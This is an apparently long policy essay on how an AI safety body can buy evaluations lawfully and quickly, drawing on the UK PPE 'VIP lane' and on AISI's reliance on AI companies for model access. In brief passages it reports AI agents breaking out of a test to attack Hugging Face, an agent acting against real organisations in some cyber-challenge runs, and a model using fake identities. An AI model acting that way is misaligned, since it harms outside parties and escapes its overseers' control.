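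In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. If a similar unexpected incident happened three weeks before the summit, the body could probably hire investigators without open competition. But it could not add the planned summit evaluations to the same contract, because the incident would not have made them necessary.

Officials have several faster lawful options for the planned evaluations. Suppose they take 21 days to write the documents, 14 to assess the bids and seven to get final approval. A full tender then requires a standstill of eight working days, about 12 calendar days, during which losing bidders can object before the department signs. With the usual 25 days for electronic bids, the total is 79 days, which leaves 61 days for the evaluations.

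| Route | Shortest bidding period in law | Likely time to a signed contract | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary open tender | 25 days for fully electronic bidding | 79 days | Leaves only 61 days for the work |
| Shortened open tender | 10 days | 64 days | The department must justify the urgency, and small suppliers may not manage a bid |
| Existing framework | None | 35 to 77 days | Only listed suppliers can bid, and the framework must cover the work |
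| Award to the only capable supplier | None | 40 days | The department must show that there is no reasonable alternative |
| Small pilot | None below about £135,000 | Two or three weeks | It can buy only a few tests |
| Grant | None | Up to four months | The recipient has more control over the work |

A shortened tender requires a state of urgency. This is a lower standard than the one for a direct award, and it does not depend on whether officials could have foreseen the problem. But a department that still has 140 days would struggle to show that allowing 25 days for bids was impractical. Cutting the period to 10 days would save only about two weeks and would favour a company that had already heard about the work and started writing its bid.

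Frameworks can be slower than officials expect. In the Public First case, an official at the government's central buying agency testified that a competition among listed market research suppliers normally took six to eight weeks, and at least two weeks even for simple jobs. Those estimates assumed that the documents were ready, so the 21 days for writing them must be added. At the normal pace, the framework would save the AI body two to 16 days compared with a full tender.

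The body could make a direct award without claiming urgency if only one organisation had the technical ability to do the evaluations. The law requires that there be no reasonable alternative, but officials often know only part of a market. They can check for alternatives by publishing the award notice early and seeing whether another supplier objects. Under the *Guidance*, a supplier has 30 days to bring a claim once it knows, or ought to know, the circumstances of the award. An early notice therefore brings most complaints before the work starts.

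A small pilot is probably the most useful fast option, because it can begin while the main tender is running. The body could pay two suppliers £60,000 each to run the same test on the same model, then share the methods and results with all the bidders for the £5 million contract so that the pilot suppliers have no secret advantage. The department cannot split the large contract to keep each part below the threshold, so the pilot must have a purpose of its own, such as finding out whether different evaluators reach the same result. The Act also allows direct awards for prototypes, but only for the early stages of design and testing.

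The main tender can also make buying for the next summit easier. According to *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards*, a government discussion paper, buyers can later give an existing supplier new contracts for similar work. The original contract must have come from a competition, and the department must have stated in the tender documents that it planned to do this. It then has roughly five years to make the further awards. Officials should include the statement in the first tender even if they are not sure they will need it.

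### Grants and the RAND letter

Grants may offer a way around the tender rules, because a grant supports the recipient's own research instead of buying a service. They suit long-term research but are less useful when a body needs a specific test by a set date. An open grant round can also take months. AISI opened its first round of grants for research on AI's wider social risks in October 2024, gave applicants about six weeks to apply and planned to make the first awards in February 2025.

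In the United States, NIST was criticized over grants it had not yet made. On 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden's executive order on AI, NIST staff told House Science Committee officials that they planned to fund AI safety research by two outside groups. A spokesperson for the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, later said there was no apparent competition, public posting or funding notice, according to the news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting on 17 November or a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

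On 14 December, six members of the committee from both parties, including Lucas and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST to complain. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) described the letter as a request for details of the funding methods and oversight. The members warned that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right". They also criticised the quality of some AI safety research, listing a report by the think tank RAND on AI and biological risks among work that had not gone through academic peer review.

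The letter did not name the two groups. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told the reporter that RAND was one of them, but Lucas's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny it, and RAND did not answer the question. If the sources were right, the choice was awkward for NIST to defend because senior RAND staff had advised extensively on the executive order that created the work. RAND had also received over $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, for work on AI and biosecurity.

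None of this shows that the grants would have been improper. American law encourages competition for federal grants but does not always require it, and RAND had relevant expertise. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. The agency was also short of money and staff, so it had good reason to seek outside help quickly. But skipping open competition would have saved little time. NIST could have published an invitation on 2 November, given applicants 30 days, and had their proposals 12 days before the letter arrived.

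In September 2024 NIST awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a joint centre on testing and evaluating AI. The university says the grant came through NIST's existing Measurement Science and Engineering programme. Such a programme already has application rules and reviewers, which makes it a good choice for a new body that needs to move quickly. There is no evidence that this grant replaced either of the two grants planned in 2023.

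The EU's AI Office used a more conventional process, advertising an open tender in the summer of 2025 for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. Its six lots covered risks such as cyber attacks and loss of control. The AI Act had set the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers, August 2026, two years in advance, so the office could begin buying about a year before it needed the results.

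## Deciding which offers to examine first

A department that buys without a tender still has to decide which offers to read first. When offers arrive faster than staff can read them, the order can determine which ones succeed, because the goods may be sold or the deadline may pass before staff reach the later offers. In spring 2020, British officials buying PPE put some offers in a separate queue, the High Priority Lane.

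### How the lane began

In March 2020 the health department set up a new buying team because the usual buyer of hospital supplies could not keep up. Companies and well-connected people were already emailing ministers, MPs and senior officials, some hoping for a profit and others wanting to help. Ministers passed the emails on and then asked what had happened to them.

The Cabinet Office's closing statement to the Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) describes how the lane began. On 22 March Emily Lawson, a national director at NHS England, asked a consultant, Hannah Bolton, to be the contact for promising leads from ministers and industry. By 28 March Bolton had become "High Priority and VIP Assessment and Closing Lead". Well-connected suppliers therefore had their own queue before the online form for everyone else opened on 30 March.

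On 23 March, Cabinet Office officials warned the health department not to appeal publicly for PPE unless it had a way to sort the replies. They predicted that frustrated suppliers would complain to ministers and MPs, and handling the complaints would distract the buyers. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, issued the appeal anyway on 10 April, and later told the Inquiry that any increase in offers was worth having. Over about 15 weeks, officials received some 25,000 offers from 15,000 suppliers. Sir Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer, suspected that the appeal had added little compared with inviting the right companies to a meeting, as the government had done for ventilators.

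The lane had no published entry rules. At first only ministers, their advisers and some senior officials knew about it, and some people whose referrals went into it did not know it existed. The Cabinet Office analysed about 420 lane cases and could identify the referrer in 305 of them. MPs, peers or their offices made 115 of those referrals. More than half of the 115 came from Hancock and four lords with a public role in PPE buying. The other 190 came mainly from health officials, overseas posts and other civil servants.

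The lane was broader than its nickname, "VIP Lane", suggests. But a good offer that arrived through the online form normally stayed on the ordinary route, although officials could tag it for priority. By mid-April, Max Cairnduff, who ran the lane, thought it had also become a "failure" route, which suppliers could reach by complaining to someone senior about their treatment elsewhere.

### What a supplier gained

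Hallett found that the lane gave suppliers three advantages, including an easier first check, for which the guidance set less demanding criteria. Officials assumed that a respected person would refer a credible supplier, but nearly two-thirds of the referrers who gave the Inquiry relevant evidence had not checked the suppliers at all.

Lane offers were also likely to move faster. Staff aimed to contact each supplier within 24 hours, and a quick start mattered because officials generally stopped taking an offer seriously after two weeks. The Cabinet Office replied that nobody enforced the 24-hour target and that the lane also had backlogs. The lane had four core caseworkers until mid-April, while the ordinary route had 55 by 9 April. At the buying team's peak, however, 38 of its 508 officials (7%) worked on the lane, which handled less than 3% of the suppliers. These officials had more buying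 experience than most of their colleagues.

The remaining advantage was a dedicated caseworker who gave the supplier feedback. Offers often arrived incomplete, and this feedback let suppliers in the lane correct mistakes that might have led to rejection outside it.

After the first sift, lane offers went through the same technical and financial checks as all other offers. In April Cairnduff suggested favouring a VIP's offer when two were otherwise equal, but the team checking product standards refused. He later told the Inquiry that he had been wrong and had "lost perspective" while "buried in an ocean of cases".

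The offer from Meller Designs, a fashion company, shows how a supplier's connection to a minister could be passed on to the officials handling its offer. Its owner, David Meller, emailed the office of Michael Gove, a Cabinet Office minister and personal friend, on 19 March. A week later, still without an answer, he spoke to Gove and to Lord Agnew, another minister. Officials then noted in their papers that Meller had "Michael Gove's ear", and the company won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Gove told the Inquiry that he had no influence over the awards and that ministers did not make them. Even so, officials handling the offer did not need to know about the friendship.

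A referral did not guarantee success. Rachel Reeves, then a Labour opposition spokesperson, referred about 20 suppliers to Gove, who asked officials to look at them closely, but the officials rejected them all. Of the 36 people who referred winning suppliers, 15 had a connection with the Conservative Party and none had a connection with any other party. This is partly to be expected, since the people who knew about the lane worked for a Conservative government, and Hallett found no evidence that anybody had designed the lane to favour the party.

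### Did the lane have better offers?

The main figures come from Hallett's July 2026 report, with some of the percentages worked out from its counts.

| | In the lane | Outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers offering PPE | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers who won contracts | 54 (12.6%) | 160 (1.05%) |
| Contracts awarded | 117 | 257 |
| Share of spending | 49% | 51% |
| Contracts made directly with manufacturers | 13 (11%) | 73 (28%) |
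| Contracts with a quality problem after final checks | 21 (18%) | 19 (7%) |

Suppliers in the lane were about 12 times as likely to win a contract as those outside it. Hallett's figure of about 13 comes from rounding the two rates to 13% and 1%. Of the 430 suppliers in the lane, 54 won contracts. At the rate for suppliers outside it, four or five would have.

Smyth (2025), a health minister, told Parliament that the lane had 52 winners, after officials discovered in April 2024 that they had left one company off the list. Using 52 barely changes the result. The uncertainty about the 430 is more serious, because a 2021 government statement, republished on the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament (2021), gave it as the number of offers, not suppliers. The Cabinet Office calculated that 6% of offers in the lane succeeded, compared with 1.4% outside it, a ratio of about four.

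Neither ratio proves bias. If 13 in every 100 lane suppliers could deliver usable PPE, but only one in every 100 other suppliers could, officials who treated everybody alike would have produced almost the same gap. Such a difference between suppliers is plausible, because anyone could fill in the online form, while a minister's office might have thrown away the most hopeless offers. Chris Hall, a manager in the buying team, told the Inquiry that the lane's advantage came from the quality of its offers. Lane contracts were also larger, worth about £36 million on average, roughly twice the average outside the lane.

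If Hall was right, the lane's contracts should also have turned out at least as well as the others. The clearest sign that they did not is that a smaller share of them were directly with manufacturers. Buying through a middleman adds a profit margin, and the buyer knows less about the factory. Data are missing for 9% of lane contracts and 23% of the rest, but this cannot explain the gap. Even if every lane contract with missing data was with a manufacturer, and none of the others were, the lane's share would be about 20%, still below the others' 28%. The department argued in its defence that middlemen understood the market and the shipping better than officials did.

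Prices are weaker evidence. Average unit prices were higher in the lane for each type of PPE, but the comparison covers only 262 single-item contracts and ignores differences in specification and delivery costs. Lane contracts also tended to come earlier, which could have raised their prices. Spotlight on Corruption's *Covid-19 Inquiry reveals scale of UK pandemic PPE procurement failure* put the extra cost at 80% per unit, which is more precise than these data can support.

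The group also said that VIP lane contracts failed at three times the rate of standard ones. The final quality checks suggest about 2.4 times. The gap is smaller on a broader measure that includes problems as minor as incorrect paperwork. In data that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) published during its hearings, 55% of VIP lane contracts had performance problems of this kind, compared with 39% of the rest. The same table lists terminated contracts separately, with three from the lane and 27 from outside. Adding them to the problem contracts would narrow the gap to 57% against 50%, but that may be too harsh on the outside suppliers, since a department can end a contract because it no longer needs the goods.

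The evidence on manufacturers and final quality undermines the claim that the lane chose better contracts. But it does not show which offers would have won in a single queue, because nobody compared the winners with the offers still waiting. Hallett thought that the government could and should have analysed the contract data at the time. When the Inquiry asked for the data, officials had to search several systems and still could not supply all of it. For 150 of the 374 contracts, they did not provide data on whether anyone had declared a conflict of interest.

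### The High Court ruling

The Good Law Project and another campaign group, EveryDoctor, challenged nine contracts with three suppliers. Two of the suppliers, PestFix and Ayanda, had links to the VIP lane, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Court rules operation of “VIP” procurement lane unlawful but refuses declaratory relief*. On 12 January 2022 the judge, O'Farrell, ruled that the lane broke the duty to treat suppliers equally under the 2015 procurement regulations. Big Issue's *Government ‘VIP’ lane for PPE companies was 'unlawful'* quoted her finding that officials had treated some offers as high priority with "no objectively justifiable grounds".

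The campaigners nevertheless received no remedy. Local Government Lawyer (2022) reported that O'Farrell refused to make a formal declaration because she thought the same companies would probably have won the contracts without the lane. English judges must normally refuse a remedy in judicial review if the outcome would very likely have been much the same. Good Law Project's *High Court finds Government PPE ‘VIP’ lane for politically connected suppliers ‘unlawful’* (2022) quotes her as saying that "the illegality is marked by this judgment".

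The ruling dealt only with the suppliers who won. It did nothing for a company whose better offer had sat too long in the ordinary queue, and such a company would struggle to prove what had happened. The law is also not fully settled. Sanchez-Graells, the Inquiry's procurement expert, was unsure whether the duty of equal treatment applied in full to extremely urgent purchases, and the Court of Appeal has never considered the lane. The Procurement Act 2023 now requires buyers to treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies different treatment.

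### The officials' defence and the Inquiry's conclusion

Officials defended the lane mainly as a way to keep senior referrers, who repeatedly chased their offers, from disrupting everyone else. At the start of April, five officials and the chief commercial officer's office dealt with one such request, about an offer that never led to a contract. Officials told the Inquiry that a separate team for such cases was "the lesser of two evils". Gove added that stopping ministers from asking questions would be to misunderstand democratic accountability.

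Officials can tell a minister what has happened to an offer without assessing it sooner, although the disruption was real and ministers do have to answer for a slow system. In the lane, the caseworker handling an offer also dealt with enquiries about it from ministers' offices. The lane also caused disruption of its own. An April 2020 update on PPE buying recorded that VIP escalation was "obstructing" more promising offers from larger manufacturers.

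Northern Ireland's buyers put all offers through the same process, whoever had referred them, and reported no difficulty with the number. They received far fewer offers, so their experience doesn't prove that a single queue would have worked in London. Sanchez-Graells found no equivalent of the lane in any other country.

Hallett identified no cronyism or corruption in the final contract decisions. But she found that some suppliers had received favourable treatment because of their connections, and that this unintended bias increased the risk of abuse. She said the high priority lane should never have been set up, and recommended that all four UK governments have no such lane and assess every offer of healthcare equipment against objective criteria.

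Labelling emails can create a similar preference without anybody deciding to set up a lane, as happened in the testing programme. Officials marked emails about testing equipment "Priority/Fast track" if they were associated with a minister or MP. Offers in the priority mailbox succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 5.4% to 7.3% elsewhere. A review of testing contracts, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), identified 50 contracted suppliers that might count as priority cases. It found no consistent process for handling them and no evidence that they could skip the standard steps.

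### The same choice at an AI safety body

An AI safety body also has to rank offers, though on a smaller scale. Researchers send expressions of interest, universities propose projects, and a minister may pass on the name of a promising start-up after a meeting. Before a summit, far more organisations may want seats than the venue can hold.

The Inquiry did not examine any AI body, so its findings are not evidence that one gives priority to offers from people with connections. The closest documented case is NIST's 2023 plan to fund two outside groups, but there is no proof that personal connections gave those groups priority.

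Invitations to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park also drew complaints. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter calling it a closed event dominated by large technology companies. They objected to the balance of guests, but that objection is not evidence that anyone got in through a favour. The government published a list of the organisations attending, which does not show whom officials turned away or why.

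Referrals can be useful in AI safety because the field is small, and a scientist who has worked with a team may know more about it than a form can convey. Hallett also accepted that the source of an offer matters, since an established manufacturer deserves more attention than a volunteer offering to knit PPE. The supplier's own record is relevant, but the referrer's status is not. If a referrer knows something useful, the body can ask for a written reference about specific work, and it should let every applicant supply one.

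### A fair way to sort offers

Suppose an AI safety body invites proposals for evaluations and receives 400, with five people to assess them. Every proposal should be submitted through one form. Ministers' offices can send anyone who contacts them the same short reply, which links to the form and asks them not to approach the assessors. In 2020, officials thought it unrealistic to expect the head of a global company to fill in an online form, but a clerk can fill it in from the executive's email or a telephone call. This takes a few minutes and puts everyone's information in the same format.

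The body should publish its criteria before it starts accepting proposals. Officials could first check quickly whether each proposal fits the planned tests and whether the team has done similar work, can start in time and has declared its ties to AI developers. They would then score the proposals that pass on quality and cost. If needs change, for example because a new model raises an unexpected cyber risk, officials can change the weights in writing and apply the new ones to every proposal.

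The clerk should keep the names of referrers on a separate list that the assessors cannot see. Applicants' names can stay on the proposals, because assessors need to judge the applicants' past work. An official with no part in the scoring should answer ministers' enquiries. The official can tell ministers which stage a proposal has reached and when to expect a decision, but cannot move it up the queue.

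The whole job takes a team of five about seven working days. At ten minutes each, the first check of 400 proposals takes about 67 hours, or 13 per assessor. If 120 pass and two people each spend 45 minutes on every proposal, the scoring takes another 180 hours, or 36 per assessor.

Somebody outside the team should then reassess a random sample of the 280 proposals rejected at the first check. A sample of 28 would take less than five hours. If two of the 28 should have passed, there may be about 20 such mistakes in total, and the team should go through all 280 again.

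The clerk can then use the hidden list to compare results. Suppose eight of the 40 applicants with an introduction won, compared with nine of the other 360. The gap between 20% and 2.5% is large enough to investigate but doesn't prove favouritism. An outside reviewer should read the eight winning proposals and the best rejected ones from applicants without an introduction, with all names removed. If the reviewer prefers the rejected proposals, the body should correct the scores before it signs any contracts.

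## Depending on AI companies for access, expertise and money

An AI safety body needs the leading AI developers' help to do its main job, so it cannot keep them out of its work the way it can hide a referrer's name from the people who score its proposals. The developers decide who sees a model before release, employ many of the people who know how to test it and sometimes help pay for research.

### What the companies control

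Access to models before release matters most. If testers find that an unreleased model gives dangerous help with a virus, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. After release, customers already have the model, and if the developer has published its weights (the files that let anyone run it), nobody can recall them.

A body without this access could still test products on sale and open-weight models, but its knowledge would be out of date. Researchers at the AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

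Testers also need versions of models that customers cannot get. If a safety filter stops a model from planning an attack on a network, the refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the filter. AISI therefore tests with some filters disabled and with access to the open internet, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. In July 2026, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI published an account a week later. Before handing over another model with its filters off, a company could reasonably ask what had changed.

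Many of the people a safety body wants to hire learned their skills at AI companies, and its outside partners often have ties to those companies too. ARC Evals, a non-profit that became a partner of the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The specialist who led another partner's work on cyber risks had previously run a safety evaluation at OpenAI.

Computing power is easier to get elsewhere. The taskforce worked with the data science team at 10 Downing Street to get it, and the government has since announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. But more computing power does not guarantee access to the best models, as eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* pointed out.

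### What voluntary access promises

The taskforce said that by September 2023 Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to "deep model access", intended to let its researchers test the models without constraint. It did not say how early it would receive the models or what "deep" included.

In spring 2024, Politico reported that AISI could not get some developers' models before release. Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned, and the committee called on the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models. Naming developers needs no new law, but it works only on companies that care what the British public thinks, and AISI would have to embarrass a developer whose next model it wanted.

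Access then improved. By April 2026 AISI had tested over 30 models from leading companies, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is roughly one a month since AISI opened, but the figure does not show how many models it received before release or how long it had to test them.

The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after their release. NIST announced the agreements in a press release but did not publish the texts. The British government published its memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both are short and voluntary, and cover economic growth as well as security. The OpenAI memorandum provides for a programme to share technical information with AISI, but sets no minimum testing period and does not specify who decides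 what AISI can publish. AISI later signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which promised to share models and data for joint work.

Confidential contracts may settle some of these points. If they do not, a company has a lot of discretion.

| Matter | What a company can do under a loose agreement | A term that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Deliver the model a few days before launch | A minimum period, such as 30 days |
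| Version | Supply an early version and keep improving it | A further test if the model's abilities change substantially |
| Depth | Offer only what paying customers get | Access with safeguards switched off |
| Confidentiality | Call ordinary information a trade secret | A list of what counts as confidential |
| Publication | Ask for changes to the findings | A right to correct errors and remove secrets, and nothing more |
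| Withdrawal | Stop supplying models without explanation | Written notice with reasons, which the body can publish |

The importance of when testers get access is easy to underestimate. Suppose testers need five days to set up, and experts then need 20 days to attack the safeguards. If the model arrives ten days before launch, the experts have five days, a quarter of what they need. The company can still truthfully announce that a government body tested its model.

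### The interruption of September 2026

In September 2026, AISI lost early access to new American models. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

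A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). After the reversal, the companies could share models but did not have to.

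Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report of the request on 24 September to the Telegraph's report. Counted from 9 September, when Kelly reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, it lasted 32 days.

American policy explains Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI better than punishment does. Anthropic had said that the model was available only to some US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The government had blocked Anthropic from releasing earlier models to foreign nationals that year. By July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). AISI had caught an earlier model, Mythos 5, using fake identities in a cyber test that month, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic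 Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to those findings. The September request also covered OpenAI, which had no such dispute with AISI.

A company's own government can stop it from cooperating with a foreign safety body, even if the company wants to. A Commons committee had warned in its report of 7 July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology.

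### The September accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

The accord has four steps, including strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

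Little is known about who will monitor the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to name an overseer within days. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's account of its job included consulting the public and industry but did not mention checking the audits. On 9 October the group said that developers must report security incidents, which is useful, but the government would learn of failures only after they happen.

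In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the accord as a positive step that left important questions open. The auditors are the obvious weak point. Companies pay for audits of their accounts too, but the law sets those auditors' duties, and in the United States a public board inspects their work and can punish them. The accord has nothing comparable yet. A company could choose a lenient auditor, read the report in private and cite the audit as a reason to give CAISSI less time with its next model.

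### How to recognise capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each company can gain a lot from favourable rules, while each member of the public loses too little to fight them. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding standard for proving such capture. A researcher has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's deliberate efforts caused the change. Public accusations of capture in AI policy seldom meet that standard.

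Carpenter had also shown, in a 2004 mathematical model of drug approval, that a regulator can favour familiar companies because it knows more about them, without improper influence. An AI safety body might likewise check an unknown start-up more closely than a developer it has tested six times. That could be capture or a sensible use of its time.

The best evidence that a safety body had been lenient to keep a company's goodwill would be a draft report that it softened at the company's request, with no new facts to justify the change. Investigators could also compare its reports on open-weight models with those on closed models of similar ability, since a developer can't withdraw access to weights it has already published. Consistently harsher reports on the open models would raise the suspicion that the body had been lenient on the closed ones. A mild report alone proves little, because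 the model may have done well.

AISI's public record does not suggest that it is timid. Besides the Mythos 5 findings, it said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But criticising the whole industry is less likely to offend a particular company than criticising its new product.

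**Shared background and career hopes.** Evaluators who came from an AI company, or hope to join one, may see risks as its staff do. Evidence from other public bodies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But in 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms that defend clients against it had, overall, pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show their skill.

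To find out which pattern applies to AI, researchers would have to compare tests by evaluators who later joined a developer with their colleagues' tests of the same company. Agreement between officials and company staff would not be enough evidence, because both may have read the same research. A list of an advisory board's members also proves little. None of the seven initial members of the Frontier AI Taskforce's first advisory board then worked for an AI developer, and three were senior national security officials. Paul Christiano had run a team at OpenAI, and Matt Clifford accepted a job at Anthropic three years later, but neither fact shows that the board gave biased advice.

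AISI leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 Microsoft joined and OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the new total of about £27 million. OpenAI said its money would not affect the choice of projects.

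Evidence from medicine gives reason for concern about company funding. A 2017 Cochrane review, which combined many earlier studies, found that trials paid for by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report favourable results than trials with other funding. But those manufacturers were paying for tests of their own drugs, whereas the Alignment Project mostly funds basic research, where a company gains less from influencing any one grant. The more likely danger is that companies influence which topics are funded. Signs of capture would include topics awkward for a funder disappearing from the next call for proposals, or a funder's staff helping to reject critics. If the fund supports topics that AI companies also consider important, that may be because those topics are important.

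**Lobbying.** Companies are entitled to argue for the rules they want, and they often know things that officials don't. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters of the EU's code of practice, while civil society groups had far less opportunity to speak. The drafters could answer that they needed to understand how the developers worked, and that the code would be useless if nobody signed it. Records of meetings, and of text that moved from a company's submission into the rules, would help show how much influence the companies had. A decision that pleases the industry is weak evidence that lobbying caused it. In the case of the September accord, companies may have lobbied for voluntary rules, but Trump had long opposed binding ones.

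### Two warnings from 2024

In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues published the most direct study of capture in AI policy. They asked 17 experts which policy outcomes in the United States would amount to capture and how companies tried to achieve them. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems get attention. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine control of information. The interviewees mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasize some goals.

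The study is useful for identifying ways companies might influence policy, but it can't show how often they succeed. Fifteen of 17 experts could agree that agenda-setting happens even if none of them had evidence that it changed a decision. The sample is also small and American.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) worried that companies with open models and companies with closed models were each seeking rules that would help them against the other. Strict safety rules could benefit a large company whose smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The committee asked the government to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and to improve governance and transparency in the technology department and AISI.

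Weak rules would confirm the fears of Wei's interviewees, and strict ones might confirm the Lords' fears, so whether companies captured a law cannot be judged from how strict it is.

Since the Lords' report, the government has published more about private shareholdings and made its agreements with companies partly public. But AISI has accepted industry money for the research fund it runs, and companies can still refuse to give it access to a model. Ministers promised to put AISI on a statutory footing when they replied to the Commons science committee's 2024 report, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026, MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

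### The case for working closely with the companies

A safety body without people from the industry would struggle to test AI models. If Hogarth had refused to hire them in 2023, he would have lost the recruits from DeepMind and Microsoft, and the summit would probably have begun before he found replacements. Waiting for a law would have taken even longer. In the meantime, only the companies would have been checking their models.

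Close cooperation has also produced results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, giving developers a chance to fix them. A hostile inspector with a legal right to access the same model might learn less, because engineers can answer questions accurately without volunteering anything the inspector didn't ask about.

This is a strong argument for how AISI began, but a weaker one for keeping access voluntary three years later. It doesn't justify secret terms, because a government can publish a page of conditions in a day.

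### Can AISI stay a trusted partner?

The dispute over AISI's future grew sharper in autumn 2026 as AI agents broke into government websites and more people called for binding rules. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as having to balance its relationships with the companies carefully against those calls for regulation.

*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, published by the Tony Blair Institute, argued that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. It recommended making AISI an independent organisation at arm's length from ministers, with no power to regulate. The Tony Blair Institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells computing power to AI developers. The donations don't make the argument wrong, but they show that the industry's money also reaches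 organisations that advise on AI policy.

Ministers have been reluctant to legislate. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer said this overstated the position, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without permission, but that is not a ban, and copyright would give AISI no access to models trained abroad.

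The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, favoured more law. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of any power to stop a release. The MPs wanted to protect AISI's voluntary work but pointed out that it does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

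Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to make AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help British AI-testing companies become trusted suppliers, and lead research on subjects such as verifying what AI agents have done. They think AISI could act as an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. They would not make it a research funder, mainly because that might overstretch its technical staff. Their plan would make AISI more useful if access stopped again, but would not replace the tests that AISI could no longer run.

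The fear of losing trust is reasonable, but it became a weaker argument against legislation in September, when AISI lost access despite having no regulatory powers. The best compromise is to give a minister or regulator the power to demand a model and delay its release, while AISI runs the tests and gives its opinion. Company engineers would still be talking to scientists who could not fine them, but they would probably be somewhat less open, knowing that a serious finding could have consequences.

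### Reducing the dependence

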